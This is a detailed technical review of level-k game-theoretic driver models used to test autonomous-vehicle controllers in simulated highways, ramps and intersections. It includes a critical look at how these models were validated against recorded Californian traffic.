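A driver therefore has to learn from later rewards as well as the immediate one. The example also shows why these drivers like to overtake. Following the slower car earns −5 every second, while holding 89 km/h in an empty lane earns 6. Over 100 seconds the difference is 1,100 points, so a lane change would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance of a violation. To rule out the worst moves, the researchers forbid drivers to change lanes when a car is alongside, or when one in the next lane is close and approaching.

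### A level-0 driver who never changes lanes

Training needs a starting point, which Li and colleagues wrote by hand. Their level-0 driver looks only at the car directly ahead:

- if it is close and approaching, brake hard;
- if it is nominal and approaching, or close and stable, brake gently;
- otherwise, maintain.

The level-0 driver never overtakes and never speeds up. It ignores a car moving over from the next lane until that car has entered the driver's lane. This is also the main weakness of the car-following rules that the simulator was meant to improve on.

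### Training one level at a time

The researchers obtained the higher levels by reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds a policy by trial and error.

1. They give every car except one the level-0 rule. The remaining car has the learner at the wheel, who at first picks each of the seven actions with equal probability.
2. They scatter a random number of cars over the road, from none to nearly as many as will fit, and run the simulation.
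3. They update their estimates of how well each action has paid after each observation, and shift the learner's probabilities towards the better actions.
4. They repeat this until the average reward settles, and save the result as the level-1 policy.
5. They give every car except one the level-1 policy, put a new learner in the remaining car, and train the level-2 policy in the same way.

Only one driver learns at a time while the rest follow a fixed policy, so the learner doesn't have to adapt to others who are also learning. This keeps the computation manageable with 30 cars. A desktop computer can simulate 200 seconds of traffic in a fraction of a second.

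The limited view makes learning harder. Standard methods assume that what a learner observes is enough to determine the odds of what comes next. That assumption fails on this highway because one car may be hidden behind another, so two situations that look identical can develop differently. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that the usual techniques often perform poorly under such conditions. Li and colleagues therefore chose an algorithm made for partial observation, which Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan had published in the 1990s in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*.

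The algorithm estimates V(m), how much better or worse than average things go after observation m, and Q(m, a), the same measure for cases where the driver responded with action a. When the highest Q for an observation exceeds V, the algorithm makes that action more likely. The simulator does this by adding 0.01 to the action's probability and rescaling all seven probabilities to sum to one. The first such update raises an action from 14.3% to 15.1%, and it takes 216 in a row to reach 90%.

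The policy remains probabilistic throughout, which is useful when observations are ambiguous. If two situations look alike but call for different actions, a driver who always responds the same way will always be wrong in one of them, while a driver who varies their response at random will sometimes be right in both. Jaakkola and colleagues note that random policies can do considerably better than deterministic ones on problems of this kind.

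They also proved that their method converges to a local maximum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve. One can't expect much more, since finding the best policy for a learner without memory is NP-hard, and no known fast method works in every case. But the proof covers a version that finishes estimating Q and V before it changes the policy, whereas Li and colleagues adjust the policy as they go. Their learning curves do level off, but "level 1" here still means a driver who responds well to level-0 traffic, given coarse sight and no memory, rather than one who has found the true best response.

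Drivers trained at different levels behave differently. In one scene, a level-2 driver has an empty lane ahead and a car slightly in front in the next lane. A level-1 driver would accelerate, but the level-2 driver learned among cars that change lanes, so it holds back in case this one cuts in.

### Two controllers in two kinds of traffic

Li and colleagues took two AV controllers from earlier work and adapted them to the seven actions.

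One of them plans by means of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the others respond. The AV is the leader and the two cars nearest behind it are the followers. For each of its own actions, the controller works out the least favourable pair of responses, and then takes the action whose worst case is best. The score it uses is

min(distance ahead, 63 m) + distance behind − closing speed × T − 6 m

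where the closing speed is that of the car behind and T is how far ahead in time the controller looks. The AV thus likes open road in front and avoids cutting off a faster car.

The other controller is a decision tree. At each step, it lists all 49 sequences of two actions, scores each with the same reward the level-k drivers use, and applies the first action of the best sequence. Its predictions keep all other cars in their current lanes at their current speeds.

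Both planners choose the AV's actions only when other cars are nearby but none is too close in its path. With no cars nearby, the AV accelerates. When a car in its path comes within a short distance (21 metres in the original setting), the AV switches to the level-0 rule.

Neither controller had any violations in traffic made up entirely of level-0 drivers, which agrees with the earlier papers that proposed the controllers. The researchers then used a mixture of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, with 10,000 runs of 200 seconds for each number of cars. Both controllers had violations in a substantial share of these runs. With 20 cars on the road, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8% of runs.

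This result is the most useful because a developer who tested only in the simpler traffic would have concluded that both controllers were safe, even though the surrounding cars had never made the moves that cause trouble.

The simulated drivers may have caused some of the violations, because Li and colleagues counted every intrusion into the AV's safe zone, whoever was at fault. But they also put level-0, level-1 and level-2 drivers in the AV's place in the same mixed traffic, and all three had few violations compared with the controllers. The traffic alone therefore can't explain the controllers' violations. The level-0 driver had the fewest because it never changed lanes. Judging AVs by violations alone would favour the most cautious one, so Li and colleagues also measured average speed.

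They then tuned the decision tree for safety with 20 cars, varying the distance at which it falls back on the level-0 rule and the relative weight of the two planned actions. The best combination starts the fallback at 23 metres instead of 21 and counts the first action 2.5 times as much as the second instead of twice as much. It lowered the violation rate to 27.5%. If each rate comes from 10,000 runs, as in the main test, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The gain is still modest, and the researchers did not check whether it holds with a different mixture of drivers.

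### Two cars, one gap

Two kinds of conflict cause many of the violations. In the simpler one, the AV comes up behind a slower car and moves left to overtake, just as the slower car moves left because the car in front of it is slower still. Say the AV is 25 metres behind and 8 metres per second faster. It can't brake during the two-second lane change, so the gap shrinks to 9 metres, and by then even hard braking is too late. The ban on moving into a lane with a close, approaching car doesn't prevent this, because the left lane was empty when both cars decided to move.

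The other conflict needs three lanes. The AV moves from the right lane to the middle to overtake, while a car in the left lane also moves to the middle. A level-k driver observes only the adjacent lanes, so the driver on the left has no information about the AV before changing lanes.

A level-1 driver has learned to drive among cars that never change lanes. The decision tree also plans as if other cars will stay in their lanes. When the two meet, both act on the wrong assumption that the other will stay in its lane. The two level-2 drivers at the slip road also collide because each acts on a wrong assumption about the other. Li and colleagues point out that human drivers cause many accidents by misjudging what others are about to do.

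However, conflicts are probably more frequent in the simulator than on real highways. The cars have no indicators, and drivers cannot see that a neighbour has begun to drift over the line. Most importantly, drivers cannot abandon a lane change, whereas a real person who saw another car heading for the same gap would usually swerve back. It is unknown how many of the violations would disappear if drivers had an eighth action, "return to lane".

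### From violations to miles

A violation rate per run is hard to compare with real driving, but it can be converted to a rate per mile. A full 200-second run at 80 km/h covers 2.76 miles. Each run ends at its first violation, so dividing 31.8% by 2.76 would understate the rate. If violations arrive at a constant rate per mile, that rate is −ln(1 − 0.318) / 2.76 = 0.139, or one violation every 7.2 miles. The distance would be 5.6 miles at the simulator's minimum speed of 62 km/h and 8.8 miles at its maximum of 98 km/h. After tuning, the rate at 80 km/h is one violation every 8.6 miles.

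A violation is not necessarily a crash. For a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the box adds 60 centimetres at each end and 10 at each side, so two such cars violate each other's zones when they are within about 1.2 metres lengthwise and 20 centimetres sideways. *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing*, an earlier conference version of the work by Li, Oyler and colleagues, treated the same box as the car itself and counted an overlap as a collision. Since the simulation stops when two boxes overlap, nobody knows how many of the cars would have touched.

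Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. Even if only one violation in a thousand led to such a crash, the decision tree would have one every 7,200 miles, several hundred times the human rate. The controllers were simple and nobody proposed to put them on the road unchanged, but the figure is still better evidence of how hostile the simulated traffic is than of how an AV would perform in real traffic. The 10,000 runs behind each rate also total less than 28,000 miles, which is enough to expose frequent mistakes but not rare ones.

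The two versions of the work give a reason to doubt that the simulator can rank two controllers, let alone predict their crash rates.

| | Conference version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5, no hard braking or hard acceleration | 7 |
| Limits of close, nominal and far | 30, 60 and 90 m | 21, 42 and 63 m |
| Level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead is | close and approaching | close and approaching, close and stable, or nominal and approaching |
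| Lane change | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Decision tree scores a plan by | distance to the car ahead | the level-k drivers' reward |
| Runs per setting | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safer controller | Stackelberg | decision tree |

In the conference version, the researchers suggested that the Stackelberg controller did better because it treats two other cars as decision makers, while the decision tree treats none as such. The controllers still differed in this way in the full version, but there the decision tree did better. Too much changed between the versions to tell what reversed the ranking, and the decision tree itself changed, so the results don't cleanly contradict each other. Still, two reasonable versions of the same simulator would have led a developer to opposite choices between the two approaches.

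In the simulator, the violation rate rises with the number of cars, then falls as the road fills up and drivers stay in their lanes. Li and colleagues cite real-world crash statistics with the same pattern. This is weak support for level-k reasoning in particular, because almost any model in which violations require both nearby cars and free space would produce such a curve.

### How much rests on level 0

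The hand-written level-0 rule affects more than the 10% of traffic that follows it. Level-1 drivers learn by responding to it, and level-2 drivers learn by responding to level-1 drivers. After training, the researchers also used the rule for every observation that a learner had met too rarely, so level-1 and level-2 drivers sometimes behave like level-0 drivers. The two AV controllers use the rule as their safe mode.

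A different level-0 rule could be just as defensible. To explain level 0, Li and colleagues describe a driver who sees a jam ahead and changes lanes without thinking about how others will react, but the level-0 driver in their simulator never changes lanes. If they had programmed the driver they describe, level-1 drivers would have learned to drive among cars that swerve without warning, and would probably have learned to leave more room. The conflicts in which both cars move into the same gap might then have become rarer, or appeared at level 2 instead. Neither version of the work reports a test that changes only the level-0 rule, which would be the natural way to find out.

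Yildiz and colleagues had already used the proportions of 10%, 60% and 30% for level-0, level-1 and level-2 pilots. They chose them because, in experiments, level 0 is the rarest of the three types, level 1 is more common than level 2, and level 3 is rare. Many other sets of numbers fit that description. Their source, which Li and colleagues also cite, is *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2009). It examined people's first responses to coordination games in a laboratory and found that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fit those responses better than quantal response equilibrium did. No drivers or pilots took part. The mixture affects the results because the decision tree's performance depends on how many neighbouring drivers change lanes without expecting the AV to do the same.

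Drivers also keep the same level throughout a run. A first response in a laboratory game is over at once, but two cars may travel side by side for minutes, and a driver who has just seen a neighbour cut in has reason to expect it again. *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), which presents a later model of pilots, criticises fixed levels for this reason and lets pilots switch levels during an encounter. The highway drivers could not do this because they remember nothing from one step to the next.

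Li and colleagues did compare their simulated drivers with real ones in two scenes from recorded American highway traffic. They replaced one car with a level-1 driver in one scene and a level-2 driver in the other. Each changed lanes to get away from a slower car ahead, as the person in the recording had done. A driver at any level above 0 might well have made the same move, so the two scenes provide little evidence about depth of reasoning. The researchers left a fuller comparison to later work.

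## Level-k drivers compared with recordings of two Californian highways

Li and colleagues had compared their simulated highway drivers with real ones in only two recorded scenes. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2020) compared newer level-k drivers with recordings of 4,003 people on two Californian highways. When the simulated drivers knew exact distances and speeds, they matched people's choices in 77% of situations on one highway and 72% on the other. With coarse observations, they matched only 40% and 46%. Matches were often easy to get, which makes the 77% less impressive.

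### The recordings

The US Federal Highway Administration made both recordings in 2005. Albaba and Yildiz used fifteen minutes of each. The sample from US-101, the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles, runs from 7:50 to 8:05 a.m. and contains 2,168 drivers. The sample from I-80 in Emeryville, near San Francisco, runs from 5:00 to 5:15 p.m. and contains 1,835 drivers.

The I-80 recording covers about 500 metres of road, with ten measurements a second for each car. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) used data from an earlier part of the same afternoon to calculate an average speed of 9.78 metres per second (35 km/h) on the ramp and the lane beside it. A car at that speed is in view for about 51 seconds, so although the recordings include many drivers, they contain little data on each.

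The recordings also contain errors. Albaba and Yildiz found contradictory accelerations, and speeds that jumped by impossible amounts from one moment to the next. A small error in position can produce such a jump. If one position is wrong by 10 centimetres, a speed calculated over a tenth of a second is wrong by 1 metre per second.

Albaba and Yildiz replaced the impossible speeds with values on a straight line between their neighbours. Two bad values between 12.0 and 12.6 metres per second, for example, become 12.2 and 12.4. They then recalculated most accelerations from the speeds two steps before and after each moment:

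a(i) = (−v(i + 2) + 8v(i + 1) − 8v(i − 1) + v(i − 2)) / 12δ

Here δ is the time between measurements. Köprülü and Yıldız instead used a more thorough reconstruction that Montanino and Punzo published in 2015, but it covers only 4:00 to 4:15, not the period that Albaba and Yildiz tested. Errors in acceleration matter for the comparison because acceleration determines whether a recorded driver counts as braking, speeding up or doing neither.

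Both highways also have more lanes than the model's five. Albaba and Yildiz treated cars in any further lane as being in the fifth, so two cars that were side by side can end up in the same place.

### A driver who watches nine cars

The highway drivers of Li and colleagues observed five cars and could not see past the next lane. The new drivers observe up to nine cars, including the car ahead in their own lane and the nearest cars ahead and behind in each of the two lanes on either side. A driver in the left lane can now see a car two lanes over that may be heading for the same gap. Drivers still do not observe the car directly behind them. They know which lane they are in, and the distance and relative speed of each car they observe.

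In the binned version, a distance is "close" below 11 metres, "nominal" up to 27 and "far" beyond that. Albaba and Yildiz chose these limits because about half of the gaps on US-101 were between 11 and 27 metres. A car is "stable" if its relative speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero, and otherwise "approaching" or "moving away". With five lanes, this gives 3¹⁸ × 5 combinations, or about 1.9 billion. The continuous version gives the driver the actual distances and speeds. Neither version adds random error.

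The seven actions are the same as before, but each acceleration now varies. "Decelerate", for example, means braking at anything from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s², a range taken from the US-101 data. The reward again combines crashes, speed, distance to the car ahead and effort. The effort penalty for changing lanes is now twice that for braking hard, whereas Li and colleagues penalised hard braking five times as much as changing lanes. The hand-written level-0 driver brakes by the same rule as theirs, but also speeds up when the road ahead is clear or the car in front is pulling away.

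With 1.9 billion combinations, the researchers could no longer keep a table with an entry for each. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q, the total reward that a driver can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Later rewards count for less, shrinking by 2.5% with each step, so a reward 27 steps away counts about half. The network takes in 19 numbers (nine distances, nine relative speeds and the lane) and produces seven, one for each action. Training works as follows:

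1. The learner takes an action, receives a reward and sees what situation comes next.
2. The program adds the reward to 0.975 times the highest Q in the new situation. If braking earns −1 and the best action afterwards is worth 8, the sum is 6.8.
3. The program adjusts the network so that its estimate for braking in the original situation moves towards 6.8.
4. It repeats this with random batches of past experience.

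The researchers trained levels 1, 2 and 3 in order, each among drivers of the level below. The drivers trained on a circular road 600 metres long, with 125 other cars for half of the training (one every 24 metres in each lane) and 100 for the other half. Each level took about 20 hours to train.

A driver chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / T), so even after training it does not always take the action with the highest Q. The temperature T falls from 50 to 1 during training, and at T = 1 the rule is the quantal response formula with a sharpness of 1. The drivers can therefore choose imprecisely as well as be wrong about other drivers.

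Albaba and Yildiz report far fewer crashes than in earlier simulators, and credit this to the wider view. They call the new crash rates realistic, citing a national average of 2 crashes per million miles. But even at the speed limit, the driver under test would have covered less than 1,700 miles at each level, a distance over which a person would be expected to have 0.003 crashes. The test is too short to confirm a crash rate as low as the human one, though it can reveal a driver who crashes much too often.

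### What counts as a match

Albaba and Yildiz compared the model with the recorded drivers one at a time. A "state" here is one combination of everything the driver can observe.

1. They listed the states each driver passed through and counted the actions taken in each.
2. They dropped states that the driver visited fewer than three times, and in a second analysis fewer than five.
3. They turned the counts into frequencies, so that two "maintain" and one "decelerate" became 67% and 33%.
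4. They compared these frequencies with the model's probabilities for the same state, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
5. They called the state a match if the test did not reject the model, and calculated the percentage of matched states for each driver.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test puts the possible outcomes in order and adds up their probabilities from first to last, once for the data and once for the model. It then takes the largest gap between the two running totals. If a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than 5% of samples drawn from the model, the test rejects the model.

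Suppose a driver visits a state three times and brakes gently each time. The modelled driver would brake gently with a probability of 55%, maintain speed with 30%, accelerate or brake hard with 5% each, change lanes with 2% for each side, and accelerate hard with 1%. A random driver picks each of the seven actions equally often. With the actions in the order in which Albaba and Yildiz list them, the running totals are:

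| Actions up to and including | Recorded driver | Modelled driver | Random driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Accelerate | 0% | 35% | 29% |
| Decelerate | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Hard accelerate | 100% | 91% | 57% |
| Hard decelerate | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| Move left | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| Move right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest gap for the modelled driver is 35 points, at "accelerate". Three choices drawn from the model would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the state is a match. For the random driver, the largest gap is 57 points, at "decelerate", and the chance of a gap that large is 54 in 343, or 16%. The state is therefore also a match for the random driver, even though the real driver braked every time and the random driver would brake one time in seven.

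### The results on both highways

Albaba and Yildiz used a random driver like this one as their benchmark. They report the model's lead over it, so subtracting that lead from the model's score gives the random driver's score.

| Matched states, average over drivers | Continuous observations | Binned observations | Random driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-101, at least 3 visits | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
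| US-101, at least 5 visits | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| I-80, at least 3 visits | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| I-80, at least 5 visits | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

On US-101 with three visits, the driver with binned observations scores only 6.2 points higher than one who picks actions at random, while the driver with continuous observations scores 42.7 points higher. On I-80 the gaps are larger, at 31.6 and 56.7 points, mainly because the random driver does much worse there.

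The I-80 result is the stronger evidence for the model. The researchers trained their drivers on neither recording, but they used US-101 to set the bins and the range of each action. They used nothing from I-80, and the continuous version lost only about five points there. Still, both samples come from Californian rush hours in the same year, so we can infer little from the result about faster or emptier roads.

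### What the bins cost

The two versions have the same reward, training method and level-0 driver. On US-101, replacing bins with exact values nearly doubled the share of matched states. Plausibly, people perceive distances more finely than "close, nominal and far". A driver 12 metres behind another car surely behaves differently from one 26 metres behind, but the binned version treats the two distances as the same.

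However, the speed bins model coarse eyesight poorly. A car closing in at 0.2 metres per second gets the same label, "approaching", as one closing in at 10. Yet the label changes from "stable" to "approaching" between 0.05 and 0.15 metres per second, a difference that few people could judge from behind the wheel. The recordings can't reliably distinguish these speeds either. A position error of one centimetre over a tenth of a second shifts the measured speed by 0.1 metres per second, so the modelled driver may react to measurement error.

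A low score for the binned driver could come from poor training as well as from its coarse observations. Training ran for at most 500,000 steps, so this driver encountered fewer than one in 3,800 of the possible combinations and had to generalise to the rest. Albaba and Yildiz note that the continuous version learned faster.

An older model gives another reason to doubt that the bins alone are to blame. *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues, 2019) tested modelled drivers who observed five cars, with the same limits for close, nominal and far. Albaba's 2021 master's thesis, *Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models*, compares these older drivers with the newer ones and with some well-known traffic rules.

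| Matched states, at least 3 visits | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cars, continuous | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Five cars, binned (2019) | 60.9% | 36.0% |
| Nine cars, binned | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| Random driver | 34.0% | 14.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| MOBIL, ignoring other drivers | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| MOBIL, considerate | 1.3% | 0.2% |

On US-101, the modelled drivers who saw five cars through bins did 20 points better than those who saw nine, but on I-80 the order is reversed. The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the older comparison used only part of the data, as Albaba points out, and a different training method. These particular bins, combined with nine cars and this training method, seem to have worked badly, but the comparison is not good evidence that human drivers have precise information. To find out how roughly people see, researchers would have to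 vary the width of the bins or gradually add random error, and look for the setting that fits the recordings best.

### How easy it was to match

The lower half of the same table gives reason to doubt the test itself. The Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from physics, scored about half as much as a random driver on US-101 and less than a third as much on I-80. Yet traffic engineers have used the formula for decades, and a random driver would be unsuitable for a simulator because it would start a lane change in 29% of decisions and brake or accelerate hard in another 29%.

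This is probably because the test rejects confident predictions more easily. If a model gives braking a 94% probability and the real driver maintains speed in two visits out of three, the test rejects the model at once. A random driver model spreads probability across the actions, so a few choices rarely contradict it. MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes, had a further disadvantage. It normally takes into account the car directly behind, but Albaba had to leave that car out because the level-k drivers don't observe it.

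With three visits and the actions in the order listed above, the test can reject the random driver only if all three choices fall among the first two actions or among the last two. It doesn't reject the random driver after three gentle brakings, as in the example, but it does after three gentle accelerations, with a p-value of 4.7%. The results differ only because of where the two actions appear in the list. If "decelerate" had been first, three gentle brakings would have given a p-value of 0.6%, and the test would have rejected the random driver. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is meant for quantities with a natural order, such as heights or waiting times, and actions such as "hard decelerate" and "move left" have none.

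More visits make the test stricter. If the driver in the example had braked gently five times out of five, the chance for the random driver would have dropped to 3%, and the test would have rejected it. This fits the steep fall in the random driver's score between three and five visits. Albaba and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2019 for the surprisingly good score of what they called the "dumb policy". The scores of the continuous version also fall, by 4 points on US-101 and 7 on I-80. Raising the threshold for rejection from 5% to 10%, as Albaba did in the thesis, lowers its US-101 score from 76.7% to 68.2%, so that score depends on choices about the test as well as on how people drive.

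The test can also err in the other direction and reject a good model, because it treats every visit as a separate decision. The recordings contain ten frames a second, and Albaba and Yildiz don't say how far apart two visits had to be. If neighbouring frames count as separate visits, a driver who brakes for one second appears to have made the same choice ten times.

If the visits are independent, the rejections are more informative than the matches. The test would reject a perfect model in at most about 5% of states. It rejected the continuous version in 23.3% of states on US-101, so that version must be wrong in at least 19% of them. Where the test did not reject it, we know only that a handful of choices did not contradict it.

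None of these comparisons includes a driver who ignores the road but chooses each action as often as people do overall. This would be a better benchmark than the random driver, because beating it would show that the model captures how people respond to the cars around them. In dense traffic, such a driver would probably brake and accelerate gently most of the time and seldom change lanes.

### Three levels, perhaps three attempts

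Level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers may each act differently in the same state. Albaba and Yildiz compare the recordings with "the GT policies" (GT is short for game-theoretical), but don't explain which level they used. They may have given each recorded person a single level for the whole drive, or counted a state as matched whenever any of the three levels passed.

In the second case, the model had three attempts at each state and the random driver only one. If each level passed in 40% of states, independently of the others, at least one would pass in 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of them. Real levels overlap a good deal, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still account for a large part of the lead. Counting this way would also weaken the link to the theory, because level-k reasoning, as Li and colleagues used it, assigns a level to a driver. Anyone building a simulator on these results would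 need to know whether one level fits the same driver from one state to the next.

It is also unclear how the researchers scored the continuous version, since exact distances almost never repeat and so no driver visits the same continuous state three times. The random driver gets practically the same score in both versions, which suggests that the researchers scored both on the same binned states. They would then have needed to choose exact distances within each bin to feed to the network, and they don't describe how they chose them.

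### How close the matches were

Albaba and Yildiz also report a "mean absolute error" between the model's probabilities and the recorded frequencies. For matched states on US-101, it is 0.71 with continuous observations and 0.50 with binned ones. For rejected states, it is 1.51 and 1.56 respectively, and it reaches 1.63 on I-80.

These figures must be sums over the seven actions, not means. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, when they have no action in common, so the mean difference is at most 2/7, or about 0.29. The thesis confirms this by giving 0.10 and 0.07 for the matched states and 0.22 for the binned rejections, a seventh of the earlier values.

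Half the sum of the absolute differences is the share of probability that would have to move between actions for the model's probabilities to equal the recorded frequencies. In an average matched state on US-101, this share is 36% for the continuous version and 25% for the binned one. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because in a state with three visits the recorded frequencies can only be multiples of a third. The continuous version matched far more states than the binned one, but less closely. One possible reason is that its probabilities are more evenly spread, which would make it harder to reject for the same reason as the random driver.

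### A driver who chooses a level

Drivers with a fixed level cannot adjust when their assumption about the others is wrong. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız let the driver choose a new level every half second. They first train policies for levels 1, 2 and 3 in the usual way, then train another network to choose among them based on what the driver currently observes. The chosen policy selects the driving action, such as braking or merging. During this second round of training, the other cars are a random mixture of levels 0 to 3.

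The setting is a single lane with a ramp joining it, modelled on the I-80 site. Drivers on the main lane can only change speed, while those on the ramp can also merge. The layout and the typical speeds and gaps come from the recording, where the gaps averaged 12.7 metres. The observations are continuous and include the distance to the end of the merging area. The level-0 driver on the ramp becomes more likely to attempt a merge as the end gets closer, and merges only if the gap looks safe.

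Köprülü and Yıldız evaluated their modelled driver by the share of 1,050 simulated runs that ended in a collision. They did not compare its choices with those of drivers on I-80.

| Driver under test | In the traffic used for training | Among drivers of the same kind | In mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
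| Chooses a level | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

In mixed traffic, the driver that chooses a level has fewer than half as many collisions as the next best driver. The level-1 driver does very poorly, and nine in ten of its collisions are with the car in front. But the driver that chooses a level is the only one that trained in mixed traffic. When each driver is tested in the traffic it trained for, the level-1 driver does just as well as the one that chooses. The table is good evidence that a driver with a fixed level does poorly in traffic it didn't train for. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing between levels, since an ordinary learner trained in the same mixture might have done equally well.

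The researchers describe the lower collision rates as more realistic. They are closer to human rates, but a commuter who merged once per working day with a 1.2% chance of crashing each time would crash about every four months. Fewer crashes also don't make a driver more human in other respects. A driver who always picks the most useful way of thinking reasons in a less bounded way than one stuck at a single level, and a simulator may need some drivers who misjudge the others.

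This driver also has no memory. It picks a level from the current positions and speeds, so it can't take into account that the driver beside it has already refused to yield twice. Albaba's thesis sketches a driver with memory, which treats another driver's level as a curve over time. The curve starts at an initial guess, ends at an assumed final level, and changes shape after every observed action. Albaba tried the idea on two merges from the I-80 recording, but reported only how the predictions change with a setting that controls the curve's flexibility.

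### Levels between the whole numbers

Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, addressed a different limitation, which is that whole-number levels cannot describe drivers who behave somewhere between them. They allowed any level from 0 to 3, including fractions. Suppose that in some state a level-0 driver moves right with a probability of 80% and a level-1 driver with a probability of 15%. A driver who moves right 40% of the time fits neither level. If the probability changed linearly between the two levels, this driver would be at about level 0.6.

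They use a smooth curve instead of a straight line, and obtain it from a Gaussian process. This is a statistical method that estimates unknown points on a curve from known ones, on the assumption that points close together have similar values. The known points in each state are the action probabilities at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. How strongly two levels a distance r apart are related depends on a formula called a Matérn kernel:

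k(r) = σ² (1 + √3 r / β) exp(−√3 r / β)

Here σ² sets the scale and β sets how quickly the relation fades as levels get further apart. With β = 0.5 and σ = 1, level 1.3 has a relation of 0.72 to level 1, 0.30 to level 2, 0.06 to level 0 and 0.02 to level 3. Its estimated policy is therefore mostly a blend of the policies of levels 1 and 2. Yaldiz and Yildiz combine six such kernels, with β from 0.25 to 1.5, and link the curves for the seven actions so that the probabilities add up to one.

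When the curves dip below zero, which a probability can't do, the researchers add the same amount to every value to bring the lowest up to zero, then rescale the values so they sum to 100%. For example, if three actions have values of 70%, 35% and −5%, adding 5 points to each and dividing by 1.15 gives about 65%, 35% and 0%.

They also prove a theorem for fractional levels, where a driver's policy is a weighted average of whole-number levels. The best response is one level above the level with the largest weight. But the proof assigns a reward of 1 to a driver who is exactly one level above the other, and 0 otherwise. Real rewards can lead to a different answer. In the slip-road game from earlier, level 0 goes and level 1 yields. Against a driver who is 60% level 1 and 40% level 0, the theorem gives level 2 as the best response, which goes. Going earns 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 on average,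 while yielding earns 4.8. The theorem doesn't account for how bad the less likely outcome is, which is often the most important factor on a road.

Yaldiz and Yildiz tested the model on US-101, again with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With binned observations, it matched 80.3% of states. Whole-number levels matched 34.8% with the same bins and 72.7% with continuous observations, as Albaba and Yildiz had reported for states with at least five visits. A model with binned observations could therefore still score highly if its levels were flexible enough. A revised version appeared in a journal as *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023).

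Much of this gain comes from the freedom to fit a separate level to every state of every driver. A search program starts from levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, tries up to 50 changes from each, and keeps the level that fits best. The state counts as a match if that level passes. The researchers thus test the level on the same choices they fitted it to, sometimes only a handful, whereas the 5% threshold assumes a model fixed in advance. Yaldiz and Yildiz themselves say the higher score is not surprising, since they have infinitely many policies to choose from. They could have fitted the level to half of a driver's visits to each state and tested it on the other half, or allowed each driver only one level.

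A developer putting these drivers into a simulator would face the same problem. Levels fitted separately to each recorded state don't specify how a driver acts in states that the person never visited, and simulated traffic contains many such states. The network in *Act to Reason* supplies a level in every situation, although nobody has checked its choices against people's.

The fitted levels lie mostly between 0 and 1.75, most commonly between 1.1 and 1.5, and are rarely above 2. Yaldiz and Yildiz point out that this agrees with the guessing game, where most people reason one or two steps ahead. The agreement is suggestive, but a level on this scale measures depth of reasoning only indirectly, because it depends on the hand-written level-0 driver and on the rewards, and the same person can have different levels in different states. In slow, dense traffic there may also be many states where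 drivers at all levels would do nearly the same thing, such as braking gently behind a slower car. Almost any level fits in those states, so the fitted level can't be used to infer how far ahead the driver was thinking.

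## Intersections without signals, and an autonomous vehicle that estimates how others reason

An AV that uses levels to predict other drivers must estimate those levels in the few seconds before two cars meet, which is harder than fitting them to a recording afterwards. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated city intersections full of level-k drivers and added an AV that estimated their levels as it drove. The AV did better than one following simple rules, but it had a built-in model of both types of driver it could meet. In an earlier two-car version, with people controlling the other car, the AV succeeded in 62 of 70 runs.

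An unsignalised intersection, such as a roundabout, has no traffic lights, so drivers must decide among themselves who goes first. According to federal figures that Tian and colleagues cite, almost 70% of deaths in American intersection crashes happen at unsignalised intersections.

### Why the highway method became too costly

Li and colleagues trained their highway drivers by reinforcement learning, with 177,147 possible observations. An intersection produces far more situations, because cars approach from several directions and turn. If we divided each car's position into a 20-by-20 grid, its speed into 5 bins and its heading into 8, one car could be in any of 16,000 states, and three cars could be in about 4 trillion combinations of states.

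Tian and colleagues, who include most of the highway team, judged that reinforcement learning would take too much computation for this. Albaba and Yildiz showed for highway driving that a neural network can replace a huge table, but Tian and colleagues had each driver work out a short plan on the spot, then trained a network to copy the planner.

### Planning one second ahead

Every quarter of a second, a driver chooses one of six actions: maintain speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard, turn left or turn right. A plan is a sequence of four actions covering one second, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible plans. For each plan, the driver adds up the rewards expected after each action, discounting later rewards by 20% per step, and picks the plan with the highest total.

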